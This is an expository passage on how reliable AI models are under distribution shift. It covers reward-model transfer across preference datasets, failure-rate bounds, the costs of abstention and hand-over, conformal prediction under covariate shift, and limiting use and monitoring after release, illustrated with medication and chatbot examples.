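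A Llama student trained on a small model's labels for the HelpSteer3 dataset chose the preferred response in 75.7% of HelpSteer3's test pairs, but in only 54.4% of the pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where guessing would give 50%. The small model's labeling errors explain only part of the low score on the Anthropic data, because a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels still reached only 61.0% there, compared with 72.6% for one trained on the Anthropic data itself.

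Across all 24 transfers, the students were on average 6.4 percentage points less accurate than a model trained on the target dataset's own labels. The gap was still 5.2 points for students trained on the original labels instead of the small model's, so most of the loss came from changing datasets.

The gap varies widely around this average. Calculated from the published accuracies, the gap with original labels is 8.4 points between helpfulness datasets and 2.0 between harmlessness datasets. In four of the 24 cases, the model trained on another dataset did better. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a Llama model trained on the RAIL dataset scored 96.5%, and one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels scored 89.3%, although RAIL has less than a third as many training examples. RAIL's labels may follow a clearer rule, but the study can't show this because the datasets differ in several ways.

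Another experiment in the study penalised changes to the internal features the student had after pre-training. The penalty raised the Llama student's accuracy on the Anthropic data from 54.4% to 61.2% and reduced the average gap from 6.4 to 5.5 points. So some of what helps a model judge unfamiliar responses seems to come from pre-training, and narrow preference training can damage it. But for a Qwen student, the penalty lowered accuracy on the same transfer from 59.4% to 56.8%.

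These are averages over whole datasets. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distance from familiar data predicts errors on individual questions. The models chose from a list of options, such as 77 possible reasons for a bank customer's message. On that task, a 0.6-billion-parameter model was right 19% of the time, compared with 79% on familiar tasks. For a four-billion-parameter model, the figures were 56% and 91%.

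The change of task hurt performance a lot, but distance was almost useless for finding the errors. The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Scores based only on distance achieved 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger, while scores based on the models' own uncertainty achieved about 0.75 and 0.80. Some distant questions were easy, and the models made confident mistakes on some that looked familiar. These results come from small models and one way of measuring distance, so distance might work better with better features.

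### From good coverage to trust

Conversely, plenty of examples of a situation in the data justify trusting the model there only if the labels are right, the examples in each category call for the same behaviour, and the remaining errors are tolerable.

If 10,000 examples about medication contain an outdated dose, more examples like them will make the model more likely to recommend that dose. Raters can also disagree. The Llama model trained and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data had the right kind of examples and the original labels, yet it disagreed with 27% of the test labels. Raters' errors may explain some of these disagreements. Training prompts that closely resemble the test also help little if the responses are poor, as when Anthropic trained on scenarios much like its test.

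Coarse categories cause a different problem, which Zhou and Li (2026) show in *RMGAP*. They took prompts about chat, writing, reasoning and safety from public benchmarks and had language models write four answers to each in different styles. For each answer, models then wrote a new prompt that made that answer the best choice. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Zhou and Li also used two paraphrases of each prompt to test whether the wording mattered.

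The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers. Of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the best chose the more suitable of two answers 70.0% of the time. No model picked the best of all four more than 49.3% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model with the best pairwise score gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request only 58% of the time. It did worst on reasoning problems, where all the answers had passed a check for correctness and differed mainly in style.

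A developer who counts prompts by topic would put all the requests about armed robbery in one category, although each calls for a different answer. The category could look well covered even if every rater had wanted a legal definition. Zhou and Li didn't examine what the reward models had trained on, so their results don't show how often this happens. Language models wrote the study's requests and answers, and real users may express their preferences more clearly or less clearly than the models did.

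### A worst-case bound

Suppose testing has shown that a chatbot fails in at most 0.01% of covered conversations, and that a missing-mass estimate puts the uncovered share of traffic at 0.5%. If the developer assumes nothing about the uncovered part, the model could fail there every time. Then

total failure rate ≤ 99.5% × 0.01% + 0.5% × 100% ≈ 0.51%.

The limit on the overall failure rate is about 0.51%, and about 98% of that comes from uncovered conversations. A service with a million conversations a day could have up to about 5,100 failures a day, only 100 of them in covered conversations. Making the model ten times as reliable on covered conversations would reduce the limit only to 0.501%, while halving the uncovered share would reduce it to 0.26%.

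Assuming that a model always fails in uncovered situations is usually very pessimistic. In the study of reward models on other datasets, models trained on original labels were wrong about 20% of the time on their own dataset and 25% on the others. In the LENS study, models trained on one group's prompts usually lost to better-matched models, but a losing answer can still be good. In the chatbot example, the uncovered part causes more failures than the covered part only if its failure rate exceeds about 2%, which is 200 times the covered rate. If the uncovered part failed 0.1% of the time, the overall failure rate would be barely above 0.01%.

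A small test can replace the assumption. If the developer samples 300 uncovered conversations and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate there, which lowers the bound on the total to about 0.015%. But the test requires real examples, and none exist for kinds of request that nobody has made yet.

Assuming the worst is more reasonable if someone is looking for failures. An attacker who discovers that an unusual format makes the model misbehave will keep using it and may tell others. Both the failure rate and the uncovered share of traffic would then rise, so even 0.51% might be too low. Traffic can also change without any attack, and the forecasts from replayed ChatGPT conversations covered only the next few months of the same product.

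### When severity matters more than coverage

The bound counts all failures equally, but a wrong dose matters much more than a badly formatted list. Suppose a pharmacist can check an answer for $5. Checking is worthwhile if the probability of failure times the cost of the harm is more than $5.

If a model fails on 2% of uncovered requests to put a list of medicines into an unusual format, and a bad list costs $10 to fix, the expected harm is $0.20 per request, and the model should answer without a check. If it fails on only 0.01% of well-covered questions about a dose, but a wrong dose causes $100,000 of harm on average, the expected harm is $10 per question, so the pharmacist should check the answer.

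The second request is the one that needs checking, even though the model is 200 times as reliable on it. To justify skipping the check, the developer would have to show that the failure rate on such requests is below 0.005%. By the rule of three, that would take about 60,000 test conversations without a failure.

### Possible responses

A developer who decides not to rely on the model in some situations has several options, which differ in what a system must detect during use.

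| Response | What the system must detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain or hand over to a person | Requests the model is likely to get wrong | Unanswered questions, staff time |
| Collect data where the gap is | Nothing, once the developer has found the gap | Labels and delay |
| Limit permitted uses | Requests outside the limits | Useful requests refused |
| Monitor after release | Failures that have already happened | Harm before anyone reacts |

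Handing conversations over to people can be expensive even if the uncovered share is small. At a million conversations a day, 0.5% is 5,000. If each takes a person five minutes, the service needs about 52 people working eight-hour shifts every day. An agent also has to stop at a safe point, because handing over halfway through a medication order could leave the record confusing.

Abstaining also has a minimum cost. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of questions, and the developer wants at most a share α of its answers to be wrong. Even a perfect filter, which refuses only questions the model would get wrong, has to refuse at least

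(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits this formula to Kotte. If the model errs on 40% of medication questions and the target is 5%, the filter must refuse at least 37%.

Real filters refuse many more questions than a perfect filter would. With a target error rate of 10%, Saeed and colleagues' system answered 33% of the questions from shifted tasks with the smaller model and 60% with the larger, compared with about 71% and 89% for a perfect filter under the formula. The error rate still exceeded the target in four of 27 tests with the smaller model and six with the larger. With a target of 5%, the system refused almost every shifted question, mostly because it had too few held-out examples to confirm that any less cautious setting was safe.

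The system also missed some obvious cases. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, every possible answer was wrong, but the system still answered about 60% of the time. It used the models' uncertainty to decide when to refuse, and the models were often confident in one of the remaining options.

A cut-off that works in one format may not work in another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a cut-off on ordinary prompts, aiming for at most 10% errors. The same cut-off gave 7.8% errors on formally worded prompts but 20.3% on prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both new formats would be uncovered if the developer sorted prompts by format, but only the step-by-step prompts exceeded the error target.

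### Conformal prediction when the questions change

Conformal prediction comes closer to a guarantee. Besides the intervals for reward scores described earlier, it can produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A system can abstain whenever the set contains more than one answer.

Suppose a developer has 99 held-out questions with known answers. For each one, the developer calculates a score that is high if the model gave the right answer a low probability. The cut-off is the 90th lowest of these scores. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

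If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right answer is in the set. This works for any model, though a bad one will produce large sets.

The ranks are no longer equally likely if the mix of questions changes. If medication questions have high scores and are ten times as common in deployment as in the held-out set, the new question's score will rank near the top more often than it would if the mix had stayed the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by weighting each held-out example by its density ratio, so that the weighted examples resemble deployment. The cut-off is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with an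 allowance for the new question's own weight.

They tested the correction on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with sets that were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Without a shift, the sets contained it 90.2% of the time. When the researchers made some kinds of measurement more common, the figure fell to 82.2%, and weighting with the true density ratios raised it to 90.8%. The weighted result also varied more between trials, because a few heavily weighted examples strongly influenced the cut-off.

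The chatbot example shows why poor coverage is still a problem. Suppose 100 held-out questions have the training mix, with 70 everyday questions, 29 about coding and one about medication. Density ratios give these groups total weights of 50, 40 and 10. A new medication question also has a weight of 10, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. For a 95% guarantee, scores at or below the cut-off must carry 95% of the total weight of 110, or 104.5. The known scores carry only 100, so the cut-off is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. If the held-out data contained no medication questions, the density ratio would be infinite and the theorem wouldn't apply.

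Stricter guarantees can require even more data. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the largest density ratio is about 21. Under a bound that scales with this ratio, 2,100 held-out examples count as only 100.

In practice the developer has to estimate the density ratios, so the guarantee depends on how good the estimates are. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimated them by training a classifier on embeddings of the prompts. They also replaced the new question's weight with the largest weight among the held-out examples, which makes sets that contain every answer less common but gives up the exact guarantee. The shortfall depends on how much the model's scores differ between the two domains.

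They tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, setting the cut-off on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model had some pairs for which the prediction sets contained the right answer much less than 90% of the time. For several models, the rate was below 90% for more than half of the pairs. The new method raised every model's median rate and made the sets only modestly larger. It needs a batch of prompts from the new domain but not their answers, so a hospital could provide its staff's questions before anyone had labelled them.

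Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, address poor overlap by leaving out new cases that have too few similar held-out examples and adjusting the cut-off for the rest. Abstaining when coverage is missing makes sense here even if the model would have been right, because the guarantee depends on comparable examples. They tested the method on predicting properties of molecules, and it's less clear which examples are comparable when the inputs are open-ended conversations. Like the other weighted methods, theirs assumes that the right answer to a given input stays the same.

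### Collecting data, limiting use and monitoring

Collecting data where the gap is can remove the need to abstain, but only if the people or models that label the new data can judge it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a small model trained on ordinary photographs to label images with 19 types of corruption, then trained a stronger model on those labels. For 11 of the 19 types, the stronger model ended up less accurate than the small one. General raters who label insulin-pump questions could cause the same problem. In the study, training on labels from several small models and learning how much weight to give each one improved the results, and the most accurate small model usually received the most weight.

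Labels can also come from ordinary use. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from people's interactions with chatbots. When its developers kept only the judgments with the largest score differences, about half, accuracy on a standard test rose to 87%. A developer could send the other half to experts. But people often ask about a dose because they don't know the right one, so their reactions may not reveal a wrong answer.

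Limiting permitted uses can be easier than recognising unfamiliar requests, because the developer chooses the limits. Driverless cars, for example, operate only in defined conditions, such as certain streets and weather. A hospital could let an agent read patients' records but not enter orders, and ordinary access controls would enforce that limit without judgment about individual requests. The agent could still encounter uncovered situations, such as two records for the same patient, but it could do less damage.

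Limits on topics are harder to enforce. Suppose the developer bans medication questions, which make up 10% of traffic, and a filter recognises 95% of them. The filter blocks 9.5% of all conversations, including many that the model would have answered correctly, and medication questions still reach the model in 0.5% of conversations. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of other questions, people lose another 0.9% of conversations that the model could have handled.

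Monitoring can reveal a change in traffic before anyone has checked whether answers are getting worse. Saeed and colleagues compared how often their models chose each option in the latest 50 questions with the models' usual rates. This test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how often each option was the right answer. Tests based on confidence or embeddings missed these changes. But the changes did not make the models less accurate, so an alarm is a reason to investigate and does not by itself prove harm.

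Monitoring for failures can be slow. If 0.5% of conversations are uncovered and the model fails in 2% of those, there is one such failure per 10,000 conversations. Reviewers who read 1,000 random conversations a day would find one about every ten days. In that time, a service with a million conversations a day would have had about 1,000 of them. If the developer can identify the uncovered conversations, reviewers who read only those would find one failure in every 50. Even so, the first failures happen before anyone can react, which may be acceptable for a badly formatted list but not for a wrong drug dose.
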